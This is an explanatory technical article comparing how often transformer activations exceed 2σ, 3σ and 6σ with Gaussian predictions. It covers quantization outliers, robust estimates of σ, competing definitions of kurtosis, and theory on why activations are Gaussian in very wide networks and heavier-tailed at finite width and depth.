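# How often neural network activations exceed two, three and more standard deviations, compared with a Gaussian

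## Activations, standard deviations and what a Gaussian predicts

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple functions. Its weights are the numbers adjusted during training, which then stay fixed for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results, which it computes again for each input. A large language model computes many millions of activations to process a single page.

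At a given point in a network, most activations are of broadly similar size and a few are much larger. Researchers measure how unusual the large ones are by comparing them with the Gaussian, or normal, distribution, the bell-shaped curve that tends to arise when many small independent effects add up. In a Gaussian, 4.55% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, 0.27% lie more than three, and practically none lie more than six. The comparison interests theorists because a neuron's input is a sum of many terms. It also matters to engineers because the largest activations determine how coarsely a computer must round the others when it stores them in few bits.

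### Neurons, tokens and the residual stream

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed function, the nonlinearity, to this number. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes a layer as y = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, each row of W holds one neuron's weights, b holds the biases and f is the nonlinearity. The pre-activations are Wx + b, and the activations are y.

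Language models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each later layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of neurons, typically four for every number in the vector, and process each token separately.

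The length of the vector is the model's width. Elhage and colleagues put it at hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A width of 4,096 is common in models with seven or eight billion weights. Each position in the vector is a channel. At each depth, a text of 1,000 tokens in a model of width 4,096 therefore gives a table of 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Each row is the full vector for one token, and each column is one channel's values across the text.

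In a toy model of width 4, suppose the residual stream for some token is (1, 0, −4, 2) and a neuron has weights (1, 3, −0.5, 0) and bias −1. The products are 1, 0, 2 and 0, which add up to 3, and the bias brings the pre-activation to 2. ReLU leaves it at 2. A second neuron, with weights (0, 1, 1, 0.5) and no bias, has a pre-activation of −3, which ReLU turns into 0, so it adds nothing to the stream for this token. The first neuron's activation is multiplied by its four output weights, (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), to give (0, 1, −1, 1). Adding this to the stream gives (1, 1, −5, 3). A real transformer also normalizes the vector, which means rescaling it, before each layer, but it adds neuron outputs to the stream in the same way.

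### Standard deviations and the Gaussian

The standard deviation, written σ, measures how far values typically lie from their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For example, the numbers 1, 1, −5 and 3 have a mean of 0, so their squared distances are 1, 1, 25 and 9. The average of these is 9, so σ is 3. The value −5 lies 1.67σ from the mean, and the two values of 1 each lie a third of σ from it. Measuring in units of σ allows comparison between layers and models whose activations differ greatly in raw size.

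The exceedance rate at kσ is the share of values more than k standard deviations from the mean, in either direction. In the toy vector, the rate at 1σ is one in four, since only −5 is strictly more than 1σ from the mean. Four values are far too few to draw conclusions about a distribution.

A Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ has a density proportional to e^(−(x−μ)²/2σ²). Because the distance from the mean is squared in the exponent, the density falls slowly near the centre and then by a larger factor with each further standard deviation. Exceedance rates measured in standard deviations are the same for every μ and σ. The last column of the table multiplies these rates by 4,096 to give the number of values expected beyond each threshold in a single token's residual stream if every value came from the same Gaussian.

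| Distance from the mean | Share of values beyond it, both sides | Expected number among 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 31.7% | 1,300 |
| 2σ | 4.55% | 186 |
| 3σ | 0.270% | 11 |
| 4σ | 0.0063% | 0.26 |
| 5σ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0023 |
| 6σ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.000008 |
| 7σ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00000001 |

Under a Gaussian, raising the threshold from 2σ to 3σ cuts the number of values beyond it by a factor of 17, while raising it from 5σ to 6σ cuts the number by a factor of 290. At a given depth, about one token in four would have a value beyond 4σ, and one in 430 would have a value beyond 5σ. A value beyond 6σ would occur about once in 124,000 tokens, the length of a novel.

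In a Gaussian, the expected count beyond 3σ is 11 per token, but chance alone moves it up or down by three or four from one token to the next, so a token with 15 such values is unremarkable. Many tokens are therefore needed to establish that the rate at 3σ is, say, 50% higher than the Gaussian rate. At 6σ, a single value in one token is already hard to reconcile with a Gaussian. The bulk here means the great majority of values, out to about 3σ, and the far tail means everything beyond about 6σ. A set of activations can match the Gaussian closely in the bulk but differ from it by many orders of magnitude in the far tail.

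### The largest of many Gaussian values

The table also implies roughly how large the largest activation should be. If we draw n values from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, about n × e^(−t²/2) of them exceed tσ, ignoring a factor that changes more slowly. The largest value should lie near the point where that number falls to one. Setting n × e^(−t²/2) = 1 gives t = √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. This t grows very slowly with n, so raising the largest value from 4σ to 5σ takes about ninety times as many draws by this estimate.

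*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025), a paper on an unrelated decision problem, proves in an appendix that this estimate is an upper bound on the average maximum. For any positive number δ, the exponential of δ times the largest of the n values is at most the sum of the exponentials of δ times each value. If the values are Gaussian with standard deviations of at most σ, each term in that sum has an average of at most e^(σ²δ²/2). Jensen's inequality allows the average and the logarithm to be exchanged, so taking logarithms and dividing by δ shows that the average maximum is at most (ln n)/δ + σ²δ/2. This bound is smallest when δ is √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n). For 4,096 values that is 4.08σ.

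The proof does not assume that the values are independent. This matters for neural networks because the channels of one vector all depend on the same input and may well be correlated. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper about random walks on networks, points out that the expected maximum is asymptotically largest when the draws are independent. Correlation among Gaussian channels therefore cannot explain a largest activation that averages 10σ or 50σ. Unequal spread can explain some of it, because if a few channels vary much more than the others, the bound has to use their σ.

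The ceiling slightly overestimates the largest value. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* also quotes Harald Cramér's sharper formula, which subtracts a correction from √(2 ln n) and gives about 3.65σ for the largest of 4,096 independent values. That figure ignores negative values. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (Orr, Ribar and Luschi, 2025) approximates the largest value of either sign as σ√(2 ln(n/π)), which is about 3.8σ for 4,096 values, 2.7σ for 128, 5.0σ for a million and 6.3σ for a billion. If activations were Gaussian, an engineer could predict the largest one to within a fraction of a σ, and processing thousands of times more text would not change the prediction much. The maximum grows faster in distributions with heavier tails.

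### Storing activations in few bits

Computers commonly store each activation in 16 bits. Quantization uses fewer bits by rounding each activation to the nearest value on a small grid. With b bits, the grid can have up to 2^b values, which is 256 for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts storage by a factor of four. It can also speed up the model, because moving numbers in and out of memory often limits a transformer more than arithmetic does, as *OneComp* (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) explains. Weights take up most of the memory in many settings, but with long texts or many simultaneous users, the numbers a model computes and keeps while running can take up nearly as much.

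The simplest grid has evenly spaced points, and its one free choice is the spacing, or step. Absmax scaling sets the step so that the grid just reaches the largest absolute value present. For a grid that is symmetric around zero, Ichikawa and colleagues give the formula as

step = largest absolute value / (2^(b−1) − 1).

The computer divides each activation by the step, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that number, along with one copy of the step for the whole group. It multiplies the whole number by the step to recover an approximate activation. Rounding changes each activation within the grid's range by at most half a step.

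At 3 bits, the formula divides the largest absolute value in the toy vector (1, 1, −5, 3) by 3, so the step is 5/3, or about 1.67. The stored whole numbers are 1, 1, −3 and 2, and the recovered vector is (1.67, 1.67, −5, 3.33), which is crude but recognizable. If the third channel held −50 instead of −5, the step would be 16.7. The other three activations would all be closer to 0 than to the next point on the grid, so they would round to 0 and the recovered vector would be (0, 0, −50, 0).

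The same thing happens at realistic width, for example when a value of 60σ replaces one of 4,096 Gaussian values, where σ is the standard deviation of the rest. Before the replacement, the largest value is typically 3.8σ.

| Bits | Stored whole numbers | Step if the largest value is 3.8σ | Step if the largest value is 60σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −7 to 7 | 0.54σ | 8.6σ |
| 8 | −127 to 127 | 0.030σ | 0.47σ |

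At 4 bits, the single large value raises half a step to 4.3σ. The other 4,095 values nearly always all lie within that distance of zero, so they all become zero. The damage is milder at 8 bits, where the ordinary values fall on about 17 of the 255 points. The 8-bit grid then represents them about as well as a 4-bit grid would without the large value.

Song and colleagues describe this as a central difficulty in quantizing transformers, where a few tokens stretch the range so much that most values are represented coarsely. Activations are also hard to quantize because they change with the input. An engineer can inspect a model's weights and choose their step size once, but a step size chosen for activations on one set of texts may not suit another.

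One way to limit the harm is to let fewer values share a step, so that a large activation reduces precision only within its own small group, but this requires storing more steps. Another is clipping, which replaces every value beyond a chosen threshold with the threshold itself. Clipping gives the ordinary values a finer grid but may cause very large errors in the few values it clips. The best threshold depends on how many outliers there are and how extreme they are.

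The tail of the distribution matters in practice because, under absmax scaling, the largest activations set the rounding error for all the others. Someone who assumes a Gaussian will design for a largest value near 4σ. If it is actually 60σ, the quantization step will be about fifteen times larger than planned.

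## How to compare an observed rate with the Gaussian one

To compare activations with a Gaussian, a researcher chooses which activations to pool, computes their mean and σ, measures the fraction that lie more than kσ from the mean, and divides it by the Gaussian fraction. For example, if 0.81% of the values lie more than 3σ from the mean, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian, the ratio is 3. Gaussian activations would give a ratio of about 1 at every threshold.

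The choice of which values to pool can change the ratio of the observed rate to the Gaussian one by orders of magnitude, and so can the method of estimating σ.

### Choosing the pool

A researcher can pool all of the about 4.1 million activations in the table of 1,000 tokens by 4,096 channels, or only those in one column (a channel) or one row (a token).

Pooling all the values in the table is useful when a layer will be stored with a single quantization step. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) pools them this way, defining an outlier as a value more than 6σ from the mean of the whole table. If the table were Gaussian, about 11,000 of its values would lie more than 3σ from the mean.

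A single column shows how one channel varies as the text changes. A Gaussian column of 1,000 values would have only about 2.7 beyond 3σ on average, so this test needs many more than 1,000 tokens. Restricting the inputs to one concept can make the values look more Gaussian. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) does this for neurons in the language model GPT-2 and measures their kurtosis, the average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴, which is 3 for a Gaussian and rises when a few values lie far out. Kurtosis approached 3 in the later layers. The same neuron may not be Gaussian over all text, because a mixture of Gaussians with different means and widths is not generally Gaussian.

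A rate computed over a row tests whether one token's channels look like draws from a single Gaussian. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why they might. Suppose a model represents each feature of the input as a random direction in the residual stream. You can generate a random direction by drawing every coordinate from a Gaussian and rescaling the result. A sum of such vectors also has Gaussian coordinates, so the kurtosis across a token's channels should average 3. In a model with 200 million weights, the kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to the same vectors. Rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, so a high one-token kurtosis shows that the model treats its individual channels differently from arbitrary directions.

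The rates for one neuron (a column) and for all neurons together (the whole table) can differ even in an untrained network. Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, shows that in a wide, randomly initialized network each neuron is Gaussian over the inputs, with a mean drawn at random from another Gaussian. The pool of all neurons is then also Gaussian, and if the means vary as much as the values around them, its σ is 1.41 times that of one neuron. A neuron whose mean lies at twice the pooled σ has half its values beyond the pooled 2σ threshold, even though its own distribution is Gaussian.

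### Gaussian channels of unequal scale

Differences in scale affect the pooled rate more than differences in mean. Suppose every channel is exactly Gaussian with mean 0, but 99% of channels have a σ of 1 and the other 1% have a σ of 10. The pooled variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, so the pooled σ is 1.41. The 6σ threshold is then 8.46, which is less than one standard deviation for a wide channel. About 40% of the values in the wide channels lie beyond it, so the pooled rate is 0.40%, two million times the Gaussian rate.

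The kurtosis of a pool of zero-mean Gaussian channels is

kurtosis = 3 × (average of σ⁴) / (average of σ²)²,

where the averages run over channels. The fraction equals 1 if all channels have the same σ and exceeds 1 otherwise, so unequal scales always push the kurtosis above 3. In the example it is 76.5. *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (2026) treats a broader family, in which the mean shifts along with the variance. Its analysis also repeats the calculation after trimming the most extreme observations, to check that they are not responsible for the whole departure from a Gaussian.

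Counting outliers understates how many values come from wide channels. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) considers a standard Gaussian contaminated by values from a Gaussian whose σ is five times as large. A cut-off at 3 catches only about 55% of the contaminating values.

A researcher can separate unequal scales from heavy tails within channels by dividing each channel by its own σ before pooling. In the example above, this restores the Gaussian rates exactly. If the rates stay high in a real network, at least some of its channels are themselves heavy-tailed. The pool still contains millions of values, so the test loses little precision.

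### Which threshold to use

The table compares the Gaussian with three other symmetric distributions and the pool of unequal channels, all scaled to the same σ. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and a density that falls exponentially with distance from the mean. The logistic distribution has similar tails but a rounded centre. The tails of a Student-t distribution fall only as a power of the distance, and a parameter called the degrees of freedom sets that power. As the degrees of freedom increase, the tails get lighter and the distribution approaches a Gaussian.

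| Distribution | Beyond 2σ | Beyond 3σ | Beyond 6σ | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.55% | 0.27% | 0.0000002% | 3 |
| Logistic | 5.18% | 0.86% | 0.0038% | 4.2 |
| Laplace | 5.91% | 1.44% | 0.021% | 6 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4.05% | 1.38% | 0.19% | infinite |
| Gaussian channels, 1% of them ten times as wide | 1.25% | 0.67% | 0.40% | 76.5 |

The first four distributions have similar rates at 2σ. The Student-t rate is lower than the Gaussian rate there, because its rare extreme values raise σ and so move the 2σ threshold outward. At 3σ, the logistic, Laplace and Student-t rates are three to five times the Gaussian rate. At 6σ, they are between 19,000 and nearly a million times the Gaussian rate.

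A rate of about 4.5% at 2σ and a bell-shaped histogram are therefore both weak evidence that activations are Gaussian. The histogram mostly shows values near the mean, and a distribution can look Gaussian there and still have heavy tails. *Expected Attention* (2025), for instance, describes the activations entering a language model's layers as approximately Gaussian apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers.

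*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives an example where the tail of the fitted distribution matters. It tests a method that fits a distribution to a small model's activations and uses the fit to estimate how often the model would produce a particular rare token. On the hardest of three types of input, a Gaussian fit underestimated the true frequency by a factor of at least 1,000 for 11 of the 12 tokens tested, while a Student-t fit with 3 degrees of freedom did so for none. The choice of distribution made little difference on the other two types of input.

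Testing the rate at a high threshold takes a lot of data. Among 4.1 million Gaussian activations, the expected number beyond 6σ is 0.008. If the values are independent, finding none there puts the true rate below about 7 in 10 million with 95% confidence, but that limit is 370 times the Gaussian rate. Finding none does rule out a logistic distribution, which would put about 150 values beyond 6σ.

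### How one large value hides the rest of the tail

Suppose a token has 4,095 activations drawn from a standard Gaussian and one activation of 100. The mean hardly changes, but the variance becomes (4,095 + 10,000)/4,096, or about 3.44, so σ rises from 1 to 1.85. The 2σ threshold therefore rises from 2 to 3.7, and on average fewer than one of the Gaussian activations exceeds it in magnitude.

| | Gaussian | With σ = 1.85, computed from all 4,096 values | With σ = 1, the spread of the ordinary values |
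|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond 2σ | 4.55% | 0.045% | 4.57% |
| Beyond 3σ | 0.27% | 0.024% | 0.29% |
| Beyond 6σ | 0.0000002% | 0.024% | 0.024% |
| Position of the large value | – | 54σ | 100σ |

With the ordinary σ, the rates at 2σ and 3σ are far below the Gaussian rates. Someone who checked only those thresholds might conclude that the activations have unusually light tails, even though the vector contains a value at 54σ and its kurtosis is about 2,060.

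In a pool of n values, none can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme value also raises the standard deviation (σ). For 4,096 values the limit is 64σ. Replacing the activation of 100 with one of 1,000 raises the largest deviation only from 54σ to just under 64σ, even though it makes the quantization step under absmax scaling ten times larger.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, find that the kurtosis of this kind of vector, with one large channel and standard Gaussian values elsewhere, grows in proportion to its width. The kurtosis is roughly the width multiplied by the square of the large value's share of the vector's sum of squares. In the example that share is 71%, so the kurtosis is 4,096 × 0.71², or about 2,060. A wider model can therefore have a higher kurtosis than a narrow one even if a single channel dominates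 both to the same degree.

Statisticians call it masking when outliers hide one another by inflating σ. *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, from the US standards agency NIST, analyzes a sample of 54 measurements whose largest value lies 3.12σ from the mean. The cut-off for a single outlier at the 5% significance level is 3.16σ, so a test that examines only the largest value finds no outliers. NIST's recommended procedure removes the most extreme value, recomputes the mean and σ, and repeats this up to a chosen number of times. It finds three outliers in the same sample.

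### Estimating σ without the outliers

A common remedy is to estimate σ from the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their median. For a Gaussian, the MAD is 0.6745σ, so the estimate is the MAD divided by 0.6745.

The toy vector (1, 1, −5, 3) has a median of 1. The distances from the median are 0, 0, 6 and 2, and their median is also 1, so the robust estimate of σ is 1/0.6745, or 1.48. The ordinary σ is 3. Changing −5 to −50 raises the ordinary σ to 22.4 but leaves the robust estimate at 1.48. In the vector with one activation of 100, the robust estimate stays very close to 1, which gives the rates in the last column of the table above.

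StatPoint's *Outlier Identification* (2005), part of a statistics program's manual, uses this estimate to calculate a modified z-score:

modified z-score = 0.6745 × (value − median) / MAD.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest flagging scores above 3.5 in absolute value. Even a Gaussian vector of width 4,096 would have about two such scores, so a flag alone does not show that the tail is heavy. StatPoint describes an alternative that judges each value against the mean and σ of the other values. This works for a single outlier, but several outliers can still mask one another.

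Rates based on a robust σ are not comparable with rates based on the ordinary one. For a Laplace distribution, the σ estimated from the median absolute deviation (MAD) is only 73% of the true σ, so the share of values beyond "2σ" is 12.8% instead of 5.9%. For a Gaussian, it is 4.55% either way. The robust σ therefore separates the two distributions better at low thresholds, but a published rate means little unless the reader knows which σ it is based on. The MAD also fails after a ReLU that sets more than half of the activations to zero, because the median and the MAD are then both 0 and the score would require division by zero. Using pre-activations avoids this problem.

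### Looking at the whole tail

A quantile-quantile plot compares activations with a Gaussian without requiring a single threshold. It plots the sorted activations against the values expected at the same ranks in a Gaussian. Gaussian data fall on a straight line. According to the documentation for JMP, a statistics program, heavy tails bend the plot into an inverted S. The lowest values fall below the line and the highest rise above it. A single outlier appears as an isolated point, whereas heavy tails make the points depart from the line gradually.

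*Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (2025) uses this plot for logits, the scores that a language model assigns to each possible next token. The extreme logits lie further out than a fitted Gaussian predicts, and a Student-t distribution describes them better. NIST recommends a similar plot alongside any formal outlier test, since a test that assumes a Gaussian may flag many values only because the data follow another distribution.

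Another approach fits only the largest 1% of absolute values, so that the rest cannot influence the result. The fit measures how quickly the exceedance rate falls as the threshold rises. Doubling the threshold from 3σ to 6σ cuts the rate by a factor of 7 for the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, 70 for the Laplace and 1.4 million for the Gaussian. At high enough thresholds, each doubling cuts the Student-t rate by a factor of 2³, or 8, where the exponent equals the degrees of freedom. For a single token of width 4,096, however, the top 1% is only 41 values. If they were independent, the estimated exponent would have a standard error of about 16%.

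### Counts of correlated values

The chance error in a count is roughly its square root if activations are independent, so a count of 1,000 values beyond 6σ would be uncertain by about 32, or 3%. The real error is usually larger, because exceedances tend to occur together. Bondarenko and colleagues found that the outliers in two late layers of BERT, a language model from Google, occurred in only a few channels. Over 97% of these outliers coincided with separators, full stops and commas.

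If the 1,000 exceedances come in groups of 100, each from a different text, there are only ten independent events, and the uncertainty is about 32% instead of 3%. Computing the rate for each text and measuring how much it varies between texts gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty.

The exceedance rate alone does not show whether extreme values occur together in the same token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares two Student-t models with 5 degrees of freedom, one with independent coordinates and one with a joint tail, where an extreme value in one coordinate makes extremes in the others more likely. Each coordinate has the same exceedance rate in both models, but the number of exceedances per token varies much more in the second.

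Measuring the rate on more text does not show how much it would change if the developers retrained the network. Bondarenko and colleagues trained each of their networks twice from different random starting points. For a transformer that classifies images, the average kurtosis was 1,018, with a standard deviation of 471 between the two runs.

### Quantities called kurtosis

Much of the work on activation outliers reports kurtosis instead of exceedance rates. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that kurtosis measures how extreme the tails are and carries almost no information about the shape of the peak. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) still uses the older interpretation, which associates positive values with both heavier tails and a sharper peak.

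That paper also writes "Kurt" for a quantity from which it has already subtracted 3, so that a Gaussian scores 0. This quantity is usually called excess kurtosis, as it is in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026). Subtracting 3 makes little difference to a value such as 271, which *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reports for a late transformer layer, but it matters for small values. A reported value of 3 matches a Gaussian if it is ordinary kurtosis, but a Laplace distribution if it is excess kurtosis.

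He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training*, use the name for something else. They first calculate the size sⱼ of each channel j, which is the square root of its average squared value across inputs. Their kurtosis is then

(average of sⱼ⁴) / (average of sⱼ²)²,

where the averages run over channels. It is 1 when all channels have the same size, and its maximum is the number of channels, which it approaches when one channel dominates. Because it compares only channel sizes, it cannot detect heavy tails within a channel. If every channel followed the same Laplace distribution, it would still be 1. It also does not subtract the mean, so a channel stuck at a large constant value counts as an outlier. He and colleagues report that subtracting the mean makes no qualitative difference to their findings.

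This formula is the same as the fraction in the earlier formula for pooled Gaussian channels, so if every channel is Gaussian with mean 0, the ordinary pooled kurtosis is exactly three times the value that He and colleagues define.

*Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) uses Kanti Mardia's multivariate kurtosis, rescaled so that its value for a Gaussian is 1. It measures each vector's distance from the mean after removing differences in channel scale and correlations between channels. The table applies these definitions to independent Gaussian channels, first with equal scales and then with 1% of them at ten times the scale of the rest.

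| Quantity | Equal channels | 1% of channels ten times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kurtosis, all values pooled | 3 | 76.5 |
| Excess kurtosis, all values pooled | 0 | 73.5 |
| Kurtosis of channel sizes (He and colleagues) | 1 | 25.5 |
| Ordinary kurtosis, one channel over tokens | 3 | 3 |
| Rescaled multivariate kurtosis (*Hierarchical Kernel Transformer*) | 1 | 1 |

Published kurtosis values also depend on which activations are pooled. *Softpick* (2025), which modifies how attention layers weight tokens, reports that the change cut kurtosis from 33,510 to 340 in a model with 340 million weights. It pooled the activations from all layers and ten texts. Kurtosis across one token's channels cannot exceed the number of channels, and a model of that size has far fewer than 33,510. The figure is therefore not comparable with the one-token values that Kaul and colleagues or Elhage and colleagues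 calculate.

A kurtosis of 3 does not show that activations are Gaussian. If two thirds of the values are 0 and the rest are split equally between −1.73 and 1.73, σ is 1 and the kurtosis is 3, but no value lies beyond 2σ. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that excess kurtosis does not determine a distribution, and also examine histograms and a second measure of distance from a Gaussian.

Kurtosis can also rise when the largest activation falls. When Bondarenko and colleagues applied one of their modifications to OPT, a language model with 125 million weights, the average largest activation fell from 340 to 63, but the average kurtosis rose from 1,778 to 19,728. The 8-bit version also became worse at predicting text. The accuracy of absmax scaling depends on how large the maximum is relative to the other values, so a smaller maximum does not help if the other values shrink by a larger factor.

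Two simpler ratios measure that imbalance directly. He and colleagues divide the largest absolute activation in each token by the median one, then average over tokens. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, first averages each channel's absolute value over tokens, then divides the largest average by the median one. Both ratios are high when the extreme value stays in one channel, but if it moves from channel to channel between tokens, He and colleagues' ratio stays high while Vemula's falls towards 1.

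## Why activations should be Gaussian in very wide networks, and heavier-tailed in real ones

Before training, a network's weights are random, so the distribution of its activations can be derived mathematically. In very wide networks, this distribution is Gaussian. At realistic widths, its tails are heavier, and they get heavier with each additional layer.

### The central limit argument

Leaving out the bias, a neuron with n inputs has the pre-activation

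z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose the inputs x are fixed and the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance c/n, where c is a constant. Dividing by n keeps the typical size of z the same for any number of inputs. Since z is a sum of independent terms, by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian when there are many terms and the sum isn't dominated by a few of them, even if the individual terms are not Gaussian. For example, if the inputs are all equal and the weights come from a uniform distribution, the kurtosis of z is 3 − 1.2/n, or 2.999 for 1,000 inputs. If one input is far larger than the rest, the distribution of z has nearly the same shape as the distribution of that input's weight.

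Theorists usually assume Gaussian weights, which make the first layer's pre-activations exactly Gaussian at any width, with a variance of c times the average squared input. The second layer's inputs depend on the first layer's random weights. For any particular first-layer weights, a second-layer pre-activation is also exactly Gaussian, with a variance of c times the average squared activation in the first layer. If the first layer is very wide, that average covers so many neurons that it hardly changes from one draw of the weights to another. The second layer is then Gaussian with a nearly constant variance, and the same reasoning applies to the third.

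Radford Neal proved this for networks with one hidden layer in 1996, and two groups extended it to deeper networks in 2018. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) covers a much broader class of architectures, including ones that reuse weights. It shows that the distance between a random network and its Gaussian limit is at most a constant times the sum of 1/√width over the hidden layers. Making every hidden layer four times as wide therefore halves the bound.

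Bounds of this kind are informative about the bulk of the distribution but not the far tail. *Normal Approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* bounds the convex distance, which is the largest error in the probability of any convex set. The interval from −kσ to kσ is convex, so the bound also applies to exceedance rates. But an error of 0.001 would be more than a third of the Gaussian rate at 3σ and 500,000 times the rate at 6σ.

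### What is random

In these results the input is fixed and the weights are random. To check them, a researcher could choose one image, initialize the network 10,000 times and record the same neuron's pre-activation each time. Measurements on a trained network instead use one set of weights and vary the input, the neuron or both.

In a single untrained network with random Gaussian weights, a layer's pre-activations for one input are independent draws from the same Gaussian, given the previous layer's activations. These values form one row of the table of activations, so each row should show Gaussian exceedance rates at any depth.

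The distribution in a column, which follows one neuron over many inputs, also depends on the data. Philipp's result that each neuron is Gaussian over the inputs makes sense if all pairs of inputs are about equally similar. If the inputs form two tight clusters, a first-layer neuron's pre-activations will usually form two clusters too. The lengths of the input vectors also matter. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every pre-activation, so a pool over inputs of different lengths mixes Gaussians with different standard deviations, even in the infinite-width limit.

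### How finite width thickens the tail

At finite width, the average squared activation in a layer varies between random draws of the weights. The next layer's pre-activations are then Gaussian with a random standard deviation σ, and pooling them over many draws gives a heavier tail than a Gaussian. The neurons in a layer are uncorrelated but not independent, because they share the same random σ.

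The size of the effect is easy to work out for ReLU. Take a layer of m neurons whose pre-activations are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. ReLU sets half of them to zero on average, so the squared activations have a mean of 1/2. Their variance is 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4, which is five times the square of the mean. Averaging over m neurons divides this ratio by m, leaving 5/m. The earlier formula for pooled Gaussian channels of unequal σ also applies to a random σ, and here it gives a kurtosis of 3 × (1 + 5/m), or 3 × (m + 5)/m. Each further layer multiplies the kurtosis by the same factor. This gives the formula that Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, derive for a network with L layers, all hidden ones of width m:

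kurtosis = 3 × ((m + 5)/m)^(L−1).

With one layer, the kurtosis is exactly 3. With 10 layers of width 1,000, it is 3 × 1.005⁹, or about 3.14, and with 50 layers of width 100, it is 3 × 1.05⁴⁹, or about 33. The kurtosis depends mainly on the ratio of depth L to width m, since it is close to 3e^(5L/m) when m is large. If depth grows more slowly than width, the distribution converges to a Gaussian.

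This effect is far too small to explain the kurtosis of activations in large language models. At width 4,096, a plain ReLU network would need about 3,700 layers to reach a kurtosis of 271, the value given earlier for a late transformer layer. The formula also describes activations pooled over many random networks, and a single row from one of them would still have a kurtosis of about 3.

### Tails that get heavier with depth

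Kurtosis is a single number, and a theorem by Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, describes how fast the tail itself falls. They use the sub-Weibull family of distributions. A variable X is sub-Weibull with tail parameter θ if, for some constant a and in suitable units,

P(|X| ≥ x) ≤ a × exp(−x^(1/θ)) for all x > 0.

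A larger θ allows a heavier tail. By the theorem, if the weights are independent Gaussians and the input is fixed, every unit in layer ℓ is sub-Weibull with θ = ℓ/2, and this is the smallest θ for which that is true. The tail in layer ℓ therefore falls roughly as exp(−x^(2/ℓ)).

| Layer | θ | Shape of the tail | Rate after doubling a threshold that 1 in 10,000 values exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | exp(−x²), Gaussian | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
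| 2 | 1 | exp(−x), exponential | 1 in 10⁸ |
| 4 | 2 | exp(−√x) | about 1 in 450,000 |

The last column ignores the constant a and other slowly varying factors.

The proof tracks the moments of the distribution, which are the averages of |X|^k. For a Gaussian, the k-th root of the k-th moment grows like √k. Each further layer multiplies the previous activations by new Gaussian weights, which contributes another factor of √k. After ℓ layers the growth is k^(ℓ/2), which corresponds to a tail parameter of ℓ/2. The theorem requires a nonlinearity that grows in proportion to its input in at least one direction, as ReLU does. It does not cover bounded functions such as tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1. Bounded activations cannot have a tail heavier than Gaussian.

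Vladimirova and colleagues also argue that normalization leaves the tail parameter unchanged, because each of its elementary operations does. This is doubtful for layer normalization, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the normalized vector always has the same length. If the next layer has Gaussian weights, its pre-activations are exactly Gaussian, because normalization has removed the random length that thickened the tail. Many transformers normalize in this way before each layer, so their pre-activations should be closer to Gaussian at the start of training than those of a plain network of the same depth.

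### Near-Gaussian at 3σ and heavy at 6σ

The tail parameter depends on depth but not on width. In layer 10, the tail eventually falls as exp(−x^(1/5)), whether the network has 10 or 10,000 neurons per layer. Width determines how far out the heavy tail begins, so this result is consistent with the central limit argument.

Noci and colleagues give a way to estimate the rates at ordinary thresholds. When depth and width grow in proportion, the moments of the output approach those of a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent log-normal one (a positive variable whose logarithm is Gaussian). The log-normal factor represents the random σ, which is a product of many small random factors, one per layer. In simulations at width 100 and depths from 1 to 50, this mixture fitted the networks closely. But they drew only 10,000 samples per network, too few to test the fit for very rare values.

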